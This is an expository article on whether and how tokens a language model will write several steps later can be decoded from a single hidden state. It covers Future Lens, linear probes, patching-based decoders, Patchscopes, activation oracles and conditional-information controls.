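# Decoding future tokens from a language model's hidden states

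## What would it mean for a hidden state to contain a future token?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text such as a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, it computes internal vectors called hidden states. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, try to recover from a single hidden state some text that the model will write only several steps later. They often succeed to a degree, but they disagree about what this means, because a word can be recoverable for reasons that have little to do with the model preparing to write it.

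### Tokens, layers and positions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model used in early work on this subject, has 50,400 entries. During training, the model processes existing text, and its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. To generate text, one feeds in a prompt, picks a token from the resulting distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

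*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New", then "York", then "City". When GPT-J produces "New", its output is a distribution for that one token position, and nothing in it is explicitly about the "York" that follows.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers in GPT-J) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention module and the output of a small feed-forward network called an MLP (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. If the Madison prompt is six tokens long, GPT-J computes 168 hidden states before it generates its first new token.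 After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The MLP works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. At every layer, each position assigns weights only to itself and the positions before it, and adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors to its own. A hidden state therefore depends only on the tokens up to its own place in the text, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. If a decoder finds "York" in the vector at "in", that information comes from the six words already there.

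This arrangement lets the model use a hidden state in two ways. The vector at "in" passes up through the layers to produce the prediction of "New". Once "New" is in the text, its position can attend back to "in" and use information stored there to help predict "York". The exception is the vector after the last layer, which is used only for the next token because no attention step follows it. Hidden states also hold information beyond the next prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists syntactic parse trees and factual associations among the things researchers have recovered from them.

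The lookahead distance, k, is the number of positions from the hidden state to the future token. For the vector at "in", "New" is at k = 1, "York" at k = 2 and "City" at k = 3. Every language model is trained to predict the token at k = 1, so lookahead in the strict sense begins at k = 2. Ma and Rui (2026) count this way in *Where's the Plan?*, but Pal and colleagues start from zero, so their N = 0 is the next token and their N = 1 corresponds to k = 2. "One token ahead" can therefore mean either "New" or "York", depending on the paper.

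### Present in principle, readable in practice

Greedy decoding is deterministic. The same prompt always yields the same next token, and adding that token gives the same longer prompt, which yields the same token after that. The context therefore fixes "York", "City" and even the thousandth token before the model has written anything.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, a transformer gives any two different prompts different final vectors at the last position, and that ordinary gradient training preserves this property. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, but billions of comparisons on six real models also found no two prompts with matching vectors. So the vector at "in" identifies the whole prompt. With unlimited time, someone could work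 out which prompt produced it, run the model on that prompt and read off "York" or even the next thousand tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that a future token can be recovered from the vector in principle, and this doesn't show that the vector holds a plan. Even recovering the prompt is hard, because the paper's efficient algorithm requires the hidden states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues left a method for the last vector alone to future work.

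In the sense of classical information theory, then, the answer to the title question is yes, and trivially so. A more useful notion comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. It carries full information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with infinite computing power could break the code, and it is worthless to anyone who cannot. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted decoders:

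Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average loss a decoder in V can reach when predicting Y from X, and Hᵥ(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If X is the hidden state at "in", Y is the token at k = 2, and V is the set of linear maps followed by a softmax, the difference between them measures how much the hidden state lowers a linear decoder's average loss compared with predicting from overall token frequencies.

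Processing can never increase classical information, but it can increase usable information, just as decryption makes a message readable without adding anything to it. This distinction makes the research question meaningful. The prompt and the model's weights fully determine what the layers compute, but the layers may still put "York" into a form that a simple decoder can read from the hidden state at "in", when the same decoder could have recovered little from the raw words. What counts as usable depends heavily on which decoder is permitted. A decoder with enough computing power could reconstruct the prompt and run the language model itself, so its success would be almost no evidence of how the hidden state is organised.

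### Tools for reading and tools for intervening

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a hidden state while the network itself stays fixed. To probe for later tokens, they run the network over a lot of text, save the vector at each position from one chosen layer, and pair it with the token two positions ahead. Then they fit the probe to these pairs and test it on new text. Even a linear probe from GPT-J's 4,096 numbers to its 50,400 vocabulary scores has about 206 million weights, enough to store many regularities of English that don't come from the hidden state. One safeguard is a control task, where researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. Barez and colleagues explain that if the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its accuracy gives little reason to think the representation contains the information. They add that a failed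 probe doesn't prove the information is absent, since it may be in a form that the probe can't express.

A lens is a decoder that turns a hidden state into a distribution over vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear map and offset to the vector. These are fitted for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output.

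Both of these aim at k = 1. The newer Jacobian lens estimates the average effect of a small change to a hidden state on the final vectors at its own position and later ones. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula. Because the average covers many distances, a high rank for "York" would indicate that the vector tends to favour "York" at this position or a later one, but would not identify a particular k. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cautions that such an average need not resemble the effect in any individual case.

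Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another run to test whether the output changes, whereas probes and lenses only read hidden states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the internal vectors from the Louvre run, overwrites a chosen vector in the Colosseum run with its saved counterpart, and checks whether the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift suggests that the model handles the landmark at the patched location.

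Patching is harder to interpret for later tokens. If patching the vector at "in" makes the model write "Paris" instead of "New", "York" disappears too, perhaps only because there is no longer a "New" for it to follow. It would be better to pair the Madison prompt with one about the Superdome, which should continue with "New Orleans". The next token would then be the same in both runs, so a switch from "York" to "Orleans" would show that the patched vector affects the token at k = 2.

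Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state, or scales a feature in it, to change the output in a particular way. A feature is a direction, or a unit of an auxiliary model, that represents one recognisable property. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", as the added vector. Steering shows how a model responds to such a change, but not whether the model relies on the same direction when its hidden states are unaltered.

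### Whose future?

"Future token" can mean either the token that comes later in an existing text written by a person or the token that the model itself will write. These are the same in the Madison Square Garden example, but they differ wherever the model would have continued the text differently from the author.

The choice between human text and the model's own output as the target affects what a probe's score means. Human text is partly unpredictable, which limits the accuracy of any decoder that has only the preceding words or something computed from them. A model's greedy output has no such limit, because the context determines it completely. If the model samples its tokens at random, the context doesn't determine the token at k = 2, and a hidden state can contain at most the probabilities of the possible tokens. Ma and Rui let each model complete its prompts greedily and trained their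 probes on the tokens it produced. Pal and colleagues also used the model's own predictions as the target, but drew their samples from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the text correctly. This brings the model's continuation closer to the text's, and it probably favours easy passages. The model's own output is the right target for claims about what it is preparing to write, because a probe trained on corpus text may only have learned how such texts usually continue.

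### Four claims

"The hidden state at 'in' contains 'York'" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it amounts to in the example | What can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A decoder recovers "York" from the vector at "in" | Probes and lenses |
| Decodable beyond simple statistics | The decoder beats guesses from token frequencies, common word pairs or the nearby words | Probes and lenses compared with such baselines |
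| Used by the model | Changing the vector changes whether the model writes "York" | Activation patching and steering |
| Computed for the sake of later tokens | Training put the information there because it lowers the loss at later positions, though it does not help to predict "New" | Comparison of models trained with and without that influence |

A probe can sometimes predict a future token from a hidden state that doesn't encode that token. For example, a vector that encodes only the coming "New" lets a probe guess "York", because "York" so often follows "New". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a starker example, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

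A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat probe results as evidence of association and argue that only an intervention can support a claim about what changes the output. In the Madison prompt, a probe may read "York" from the hidden state at "in", but when the model writes "York", it can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden" and ignore that state. Ma and Rui found this pattern in rhyming verse. In most of the models they tested, swapping the vector at the line break had almost no effect on the coming rhyme, even where probes read the rhyme from it well. However, a patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the vector. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that other components sometimes take over when an experimenter disrupts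 the usual one, which hides part of its contribution.

"For the sake of" describes training and does not imply that the model has intentions. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". If that representation is removed, the model no longer writes "Austin" two tokens later, so the model does use it. The model hardly needs it to predict the next word, "is". But "Austin" might be represented there merely because "Texas" calls up a cluster of associations that help predict next words in general. Editing a trained model's vectors can show that a feature does not affect the current prediction, but it cannot show why training produced the feature. To investigate that, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, changed the training itself so that the loss at later positions could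 not shape the computation at earlier ones. They wanted to distinguish pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one position because it will help later, from breadcrumbs, in which later positions merely reuse what helped with the current prediction.

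## How can later tokens be read out of one hidden state?

Most work on this question starts from *Future Lens*. Pal and colleagues asked whether one hidden state of GPT-J, from one layer at one position, is enough to predict the tokens that GPT-J will write two, three and four positions later. They built four decoders. Two are linear maps, and the other two insert the hidden state into GPT-J in the middle of an unrelated text and let GPT-J continue from there.

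### Two linear decoders

Let h be the vector at "in" in "Madison Square Garden is located in", after some layer. The simplest decoder maps h straight to vocabulary scores:

p̂ₖ = softmax(gₖ(h))

Here gₖ is a linear map, and p̂ₖ is an estimate of GPT-J's own distribution for the token at distance k. Pal and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 28 layers and each distance from 1 to 4, which makes 112 maps.

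The second decoder extends the tuned lens to later positions. Its linear map estimates the final-layer vector at the later position, and GPT-J's own output head D then turns the result into probabilities:

ĥₖ = fₖ(h), p̂ₖ = D(ĥₖ)

To decode "York" (k = 2), the map f₂ is trained to reproduce the final-layer vector at "New", because GPT-J predicts "York" from that vector. f₂ has about 17 million weights, whereas a map directly to the vocabulary would have 206 million, because GPT-J's output head already converts final-layer vectors into scores for vocabulary entries.

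Neither linear decoder sees the word "New". Both have to get from the vector at "in" to "York" or "City" in a single step.

### Two decoders that reuse GPT-J

The third decoder uses the patching operation from the previous section, but for reading. Pal and colleagues run GPT-J on a generic prompt c that has nothing to do with Madison Square Garden, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At the last position of this prompt, M, they overwrite the vector with h, at the same layer that h came from. GPT-J then finishes its computation:

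p̂ₖ = G(c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁ with h_M := h)

G is the whole model, and x₁, …, xₖ₋₁ are the tokens GPT-J generated after the original prompt (none when k = 1). If the model predicts "New" after a generic prompt such as "tell me more about", the prediction must come from the transplanted vector. To decode "York", Pal and colleagues append "New" to the generic prompt and read the model's next prediction. They tried four such prompts and did no training.

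A failure with a fixed prompt might only mean that the prompt was a poor one. The fourth decoder therefore replaces the words with a soft prompt, a series of vectors that enter the model in place of word embeddings and need not correspond to any words. It has ten vectors, about 41,000 numbers in all, and each layer has its own soft prompt. GPT-J's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the ten vectors to minimise

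KL(p̂ₖ ; pₖ)

where pₖ is GPT-J's distribution in the original context. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical.

For the Madison Square Garden prompt and layer 14, the learned-prompt method goes as follows:

1. Run GPT-J on "Madison Square Garden is located in" and save the vector at "in" after layer 14.
2. Run GPT-J on the ten learned vectors. After layer 14, replace the vector at the tenth position with the saved one.
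3. Let layers 15 to 28 finish. The prediction at the tenth position is the decoder's guess for k = 1, ideally "New".
4. Append "New", whatever the decoder guessed. This new token passes through all 28 layers, and from layer 15 onwards it can attend to the transplanted vector. The prediction at "New" is the guess for k = 2.
5. Append "York" and read off the guess for k = 3.

At step 4, GPT-J has "New", the soft prompt and one hidden state from the original text, but not the words "Madison Square Garden". "New" alone could be followed by "Zealand", "Jersey" or "Orleans", so the information that favours "York" has to come from the hidden state. Training adjusts the soft prompt's ten vectors to reduce the difference between this prediction and the one GPT-J makes after "Madison Square Garden is located in New".

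The four decoders therefore don't work from the same evidence:

| Decoder | Evidence for decoding "City" (k = 3) | Parts of GPT-J it reuses | Trained values per map or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to vocabulary | Vector at "in" | None | About 206 million |
| Linear, to later state | Vector at "in" | Output head | About 17 million |
| Fixed prompt | Vector at "in", plus "New" and "York" | The whole model, with the vector entering partway | None |
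| Learned prompt | Vector at "in", plus "New" and "York" | The whole model, with the vector entering partway | About 41,000 |

### What they recovered

Pal and colleagues drew their text from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection on which GPT-J was trained. They used 100,000 token positions to train the linear maps, 10,000 of these to train the soft prompts, and 1,000 others for testing. The test positions had 535 tokens of preceding text on average and, like the training positions, were ones where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The main measure is how often the decoder's top token was also GPT-J's top token. These are the results at each method's best layer, with distances converted to k:

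| Decoder | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear, to later state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A bigram baseline, built from counts of adjacent tokens in 900,000 Pile documents, reached 20.1% at k = 2. The learned prompt more than doubled that figure, while the fixed prompts barely matched it. The linear maps beat the baseline by seven to nine points, but how much such a margin proves depends on what else could have predicted the token.

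The two linear decoders lose accuracy with distance, as expected, but the fixed prompt gains accuracy and the learned prompt stays roughly level. This is probably because the prompt decoders are also given the real tokens of the continuation that come before the target. At k = 4 they have three of these, and a model given "New York City" can often predict the next token without much help from the transplanted vector. The 46.9% at k = 4 therefore measures how well GPT-J predicts from the vector at "in" and those three tokens together, and doesn't show that the vector alone reveals the fourth token almost as well as the second.

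Pal and colleagues also measured surprisal, the negative log of the probability that GPT-J gave to the decoder's top token. At k = 2, surprisal averaged 4.5 for the learned prompt, 8.8 for the fixed prompt and over 14 for both linear maps. So when the linear maps were wrong, they tended to pick tokens to which GPT-J gave almost no probability, while the learned prompt's mistakes were closer to plausible continuations.

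Accuracy also depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. With the learned prompt at k = 2, accuracy was 26% when confidence was below 30%, 57% between 30% and 60%, 77% between 60% and 90%, and 95% above 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", was slightly lower than overall, at 44%, 42% and 37% for k = 2, 3 and 4, which suggests that the successes don't come mostly from such names.

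At k = 2, the learned prompt did best with vectors from layer 14, halfway up the model, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. However, the method itself favours this result, because an appended token can attend to the transplanted vector only in the layers above the transplant. A vector from layer 26 has two layers in which to influence the guess for "York", and one from layer 28 has none. Linear maps don't have this restriction. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied *Future Lens*-style linear maps at the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an", and found a forecast of the following word in late layers.

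Pal and colleagues also used the learned prompts to build a display that shows a four-token guess for every layer and position of a text. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the vectors at "from" in early layers give places such as "Oklahoma" and "Australia". The word "movie" begins to appear around layer 6, and at layer 25 the vector gives "Back to the Future" with high confidence. At the end of "Marty", several middle layers give "Donough" as the second token, after first tokens as varied as "Greenberg", "Walsh" and "Mc". GPT-J is unlikely to write "GreenbergDonough". Each cell shows what one vector yields in an artificial context, so it is not a reliable preview of the model's output.

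### Why the model's own layers read more

A linear map computes each token's score as a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it can't perform a further step of reasoning or look anything up. Suppose the vector at "in" encodes that the location of Madison Square Garden should come next, but the earlier layers haven't yet retrieved the city. GPT-J's remaining layers may be able to retrieve it, because training on the Pile stored such associations in their weights. The linear map would have to learn the same association from 100,000 examples, in which Madison Square Garden may never occur.

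The results by token type fit this explanation. At layer 14, the learned prompt had its largest advantage when the last token of the context was a lowercase token starting with a space (51.9%, against 20.8% and 26.4% for the linear maps) or a token of four or more characters (52.1%, against about 24%). Pal and colleagues suggest that the vector contains the information needed to complete long words, but in a form that a linear map can't reach directly. They also write that the learned prompt was better for every type of token, but their results include one exception. For uppercase fragments without a leading space, the learned prompt reached 23.3% and the linear maps 26.3% and 29.2%. Only about 24 of the 1,000 test tokens were of this kind, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

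The difference between 29.2% and 48.4% can't all be due to information that linear maps can't read, because the learned prompt also has the intervening token. A fairer comparison would give the linear map "New" too, or test the learned prompt with "New" and a vector from an unrelated text. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the 19-point difference comes from GPT-J's later layers and how much from the extra token.

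Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a mathematical account of what linear readouts miss. Their subject is the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced. It averages the effects of small changes in h over a thousand prompts, and no one trains it to match future tokens. Yan and colleagues nevertheless show that it is closely related to the second decoder in *Future Lens*. Let f(h) be the average final-layer vector over the present and later positions. The best linear prediction of f(h) from h, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

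W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

while the Jacobian lens uses the average derivative E[∂f/∂h]. Integration by parts turns that average into −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) is the gradient of the log density of h. For a normal distribution with mean μ, s(h) equals −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives exactly W*. So if hidden states were normally distributed, the Jacobian lens would be the best linear map to an averaged future state.

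One error arises because real hidden states aren't normally distributed. A second remains even with the best possible slope, because a linear map can't exactly match the curved function f. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest for early layers and shrank towards the output. This agrees with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the Jacobian lens's readouts in roughly the first third of the layers as noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

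Although the lens averages influence over all later positions, Yan and colleagues found that most of the measured influence falls on the same or neighbouring positions, and on a few special positions that affect, or are affected by, many others. When they rebuilt the lens without each position's influence on itself, it recovered fewer of the intermediate concepts that the test prompts called for, with an average of 15.0 layer-and-position cells containing one instead of 18.7. They had hoped this change would separate next-token prediction from the reading of concepts, and they conclude that the two are more entangled than they expected.

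Linear probes trained for a particular distance become less accurate on ordinary text as that distance increases. Ma and Rui trained them on model-written continuations of Pile passages and found that accuracy fell steadily until, at k = 8, it matched a baseline that uses only token frequencies. They used 1,000 training sequences, so a probe trained on more data, or a nonlinear one, might predict tokens further ahead.

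### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, turned the transplanting of hidden states into a general method. An experimenter takes a hidden state h from a source prompt, optionally transforms it with a function f, and writes it into another run:

h* ← f(h)

Five choices define the reading: the target prompt, the position in it, the function f, the model that runs the target prompt, and the layer at which the vector enters. Many older methods are particular settings of these choices. The logit lens and the tuned lens both target the last layer and differ only in f. The prompt decoders in *Future Lens* keep the same model and layer and change only the prompt.

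One new reader in this framework uses a target prompt that lists a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replace the placeholder's vector with h, and the model continues the pattern by writing the token it decodes from h. Without any training, this method predicted the model's next token from intermediate states better than either the logit lens or the tuned lens, from layer 10 upwards in four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. The experiment covers only k = 1, but its result agrees with the earlier finding that a model's own layers read its hidden states better than a linear map does.

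In another experiment, they took the vector for the last token of a subject, such as "States" in "United States", and transplanted it into "The largest city in x". They compared this with linear probes on twelve tasks covering facts and common knowledge in GPT-J. Transplanting did significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one. In naming the chief executives of companies, transplanting was 47.8% accurate and the probe 5.0%. However, the scoring favored transplanting. Its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one of the possible target layers, while the probe had a single guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples to train and test the probe on.

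Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the transplant replaces the placeholder's vector at only one layer. When several tokens are decoded, the later ones can still attend to the placeholder's original vectors in the layers below, which may interfere with the reading. In *Future Lens*, the appended "New" can likewise attend to the generic prompt up to layer 14. This could be one reason a learned prompt works better than a fixed one, since training can produce vectors that interfere less.

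The layers after the transplant can add information, so a successful reading doesn't guarantee that the vector itself stored everything that comes out. Those layers can't draw further on the source prompt, though, because only the vector is transplanted. So if the learned prompt yields "York", the vector at "in", together with "New", contains enough for GPT-J's later layers to produce it. The vector may contain "York" itself, or only something like "Madison Square Garden, location", from which those layers derive "York".

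### Knowledge that comes from the decoder

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far a decoder's own knowledge can account for its answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text instead of hidden states, and it averaged 64% accuracy on six kinds of factual question used in earlier work. A decoder trained to read the hidden states also reached 64%, while an untrained Patchscopes-style decoder reached 38%. Answering such questions this accurately therefore requires no information from the hidden states beyond the input text.

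They then invented people with fictional countries, foods and sports, and fine-tuned a model on these facts. A decoder that had not learned the facts scored zero on all six attributes, even though the model under study had learned them. In the reverse experiment, only the decoder had learned the facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero here too, but the scores ranged from 12% to 50%. Since each attribute had at most ten possible values, some correct answers were probably guesses. Either way, the fictional vocabulary came from the decoder, because the model under study had never been trained on it.

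In *Future Lens* the decoder and the model under study are both GPT-J. Any fact the decoder adds is therefore one GPT-J has already learned, but this particular vector may not yet encode it. The weaker linear map is less likely to add such facts, so its 29.2% is better evidence about how the vector is organised than the learned prompt's 48.4%. The 48.4% is better evidence about what the rest of the model could do with the vector. Both figures measure what Xu and colleagues call usable information, each for a different family of decoders.

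### Trained decoders since 2025

More recent decoders are entire language models that researchers fine-tune to read hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one that answers questions in ordinary language about the vectors it receives. They add each vector v to the decoder's own hidden state h at a placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

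Part of the training extends the *Future Lens* task. The decoder receives 1 to 20 consecutive vectors and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that come before or after them. Unlike Pal and colleagues' prompt decoders, when in use it has to generate all of this text without being given the true tokens along the way.

Karvonen and colleagues mainly evaluated the decoder on auditing tasks, so their results don't give an accuracy for each distance k. One task does help show whether the decoder reads information from the hidden states or relies on its own knowledge. They used 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The decoder came from the original model, which had not learned the secret words, and the prompts didn't reveal them. It still named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The information must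 have come from the hidden states, although a word that a model has learned to avoid is not a token it is about to write.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a decoder to predict 16 tokens of web text from Llama 3.1's hidden states over the previous 16. An encoder first reduces each hidden state to 16 active features from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder gets information about the earlier text only through these features, so a researcher can inspect which ones led to a prediction. As in *Future Lens*, the decoder is also given the true tokens up to the one it has to predict. Its loss fell steadily during training, but because it reads 16 positions together, this doesn't show how much information about later tokens any one hidden state holds.

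These later decoders also have a problem with their training task. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that predicting the continuation of web text mostly requires knowing the preceding text. A decoder can do well by reconstructing that text from the hidden states and continuing it, without reading anything about what the model was going to write. They replaced the web text with reasoning generated by the model under study, where the right answer depends on the model's own behaviour, but the score on their benchmark rose only from 0.244 to 0.274. Better question-and-answer data raised it to 0.310. They expect natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe hidden states in words, to be a better starting point than predicting past and future tokens.

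Bauer and colleagues also compared one hidden state with many. They asked a decoder why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and graded its explanations out of 5. The explanations averaged 1.26 when the decoder was given only the last vector, and 2.10 when it was given the vectors at the last 50 positions. The higher score also beat Qwen3-8B's own score when it was asked the same question with the full text. A guess at the next few tokens may be enough for engineers who want to generate text faster. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites *Future Lens* as a rationale for drawing such guesses from added mask tokens.

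## How much of what a decoder reads is ordinary predictability?

Text is predictable enough that a decoder can often get a future token right without reading that token from the hidden state. In a text about Madison Square Garden, a probe may predict "York" from the vector at "in" because "York" is a common token in its data. The vector may encode only the next token, "New", which is usually followed by "York", or only the topic of the text. Or the probe may have memorised during training what tends to come after "in". Each explanation needs a different control.

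### Frequent tokens and frequent pairs

A decoder should at least beat a unigram baseline, which ignores the hidden state and always guesses the most frequent tokens. In the *Future Lens* test set, 17.3% of the tokens that GPT-J generated at k = 2 were punctuation, so a decoder that used only token frequencies would be right some of the time. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the decoder's five best guesses. The baseline scores higher on this measure because it can guess five common tokens at every position.

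A bigram baseline predicts each token from the one before it, such as "York" from "New". A decoder that beats it must be using more than the regularities of adjacent pairs. However, the baseline uses the token just before the target, which most probes don't get. A probe could therefore do worse than the baseline while still reading information from the hidden state that the baseline lacks. A better comparison gives that token to both and measures how much the hidden state improves the prediction.

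### Information beyond the next token

Let x₁ be the token at k = 1 and x₂ the token at k = 2. The conditional information in the hidden state h is

I(h; x₂ | x₁) = H(x₂ | x₁) − H(x₂ | x₁, h)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about x₂ after we know the next token, and the second is the uncertainty after we know both the next token and the hidden state. The difference is how many bits of information the hidden state gives about x₂ beyond what the next token gives.

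Suppose that half of all texts continue with "New York" and half with "Los Angeles", and that the hidden state stores only the next token, x₁. A probe can read "New" or "Los" from the state and predict the token after it, x₂, every time, so it scores 100% at k = 2. But x₁ already determines x₂, so H(x₂ | x₁) is zero and the hidden state adds no information about x₂ beyond what x₁ provides.

Now suppose that the next token is always "the", and that "cat" and "dog" follow it equally often. Knowing the next token doesn't help predict the one after it, so one bit of uncertainty remains. If a probe still predicts that later token with 100% accuracy, the hidden state must contain that bit, which the model didn't need in order to predict "the". The two probes have the same accuracy, but only the second shows that the hidden state contains information beyond the next token.

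Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's, instead of using the conditional measure, can mislead, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conditional probing*. In a mixture of the two cases, half of the texts continue with "New York", a quarter with "the cat" and a quarter with "the dog". The hidden state stores which animal would come if an animal came, but not whether one will. A probe predicts the token after next correctly 50% of the time from the state alone and 75% of the time from the next token alone. Subtraction gives minus 25 points, which suggests that the state is useless, but a probe given both is right 100% of the time.

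| Continuations | What the state stores | Score from state alone | Score from next token alone | Score from both | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New York" or "Los Angeles" | The next token | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "the cat" or "the dog" | The animal | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| "New York", "the cat" or "the dog" | The animal, if one comes | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.5 |

To measure this in a real network, Hewitt and Ethayarajh's team trains two probes. One receives the baseline information together with the hidden state, and the other receives the baseline information with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference in their average loss estimates a conditional version of the usable information defined earlier:

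Iᵥ(h → x₂ | x₁) = Hᵥ(x₂ | x₁) − Hᵥ(x₂ | x₁, h)

They applied the method to parts of speech rather than future tokens, with each word's context-free embedding as the baseline. In the second layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, subtraction gave 0.16 bits and conditioning gave 0.20. In the transformer RoBERTa, subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers, but conditioning showed that only the part already available from the embedding faded. For future tokens, the baseline would be the embedding of the intervening token.

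A positive result can occur even when the model needed the information to predict the next token. In the cat-and-dog case the next token was certain, but usually the model spreads probability over several candidates. Suppose it gives 70% to "the" and 30% to "Rex". Even after "the" appears, the 30% for "Rex" suggests that the text is about to mention a dog. The hidden state then adds information about x₂, but the model needed the same information to set its probabilities for x₁.

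Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found signs that linear decoders draw on such information. They removed individual features from the hidden states of Gemma 2 and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens at several distances, and measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps relied on most. At every distance, the maps aligned better with features that mattered mainly for the next prediction. This is a correlation across features, so it doesn't measure the number of extra bits, but it suggests that a linear decoder's success at k = 2 depends a good deal on what the model computes for k = 1.

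### What the text alone would give

Conditioning on the next token doesn't rule out the possibility that a probe succeeds by using information about earlier text. In the cat-and-dog case, the text may have mentioned barking three words earlier. A hidden state that only recorded "barking" would let a probe predict "dog", and the conditional measure would still be one bit. Likewise, a state that encodes "this is a court report" makes "judge" and "jury" easier to guess, however far ahead they appear.

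Hidden states store past content. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on 428,000 Pile tokens to recover the current token and the three before it from single hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens was high in the early layers and declined gradually, while accuracy for the next token rose. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the individual tokens became hard to recover within the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces them with a representation of the whole name. If so, a baseline that uses only the last few words is too weak, because the state may carry the meaning of a name after its individual tokens have become hard to recover.

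The natural control is a predictor that receives the same context as text. The hidden state is a function of that text, so in the classical sense it adds no information once the text is known. The comparison therefore makes sense only for decoders of limited power, and its outcome depends on how powerful the text-only predictor is. If that predictor is the language model itself, writing its greedy continuation, it predicts the model's future tokens perfectly and no decoder of hidden states can beat it. Almost any hidden state would allow better predictions than a trigram table. A useful control would be a small network with about as much capacity and training data as the probe, trained to predict x₂ directly from the words.

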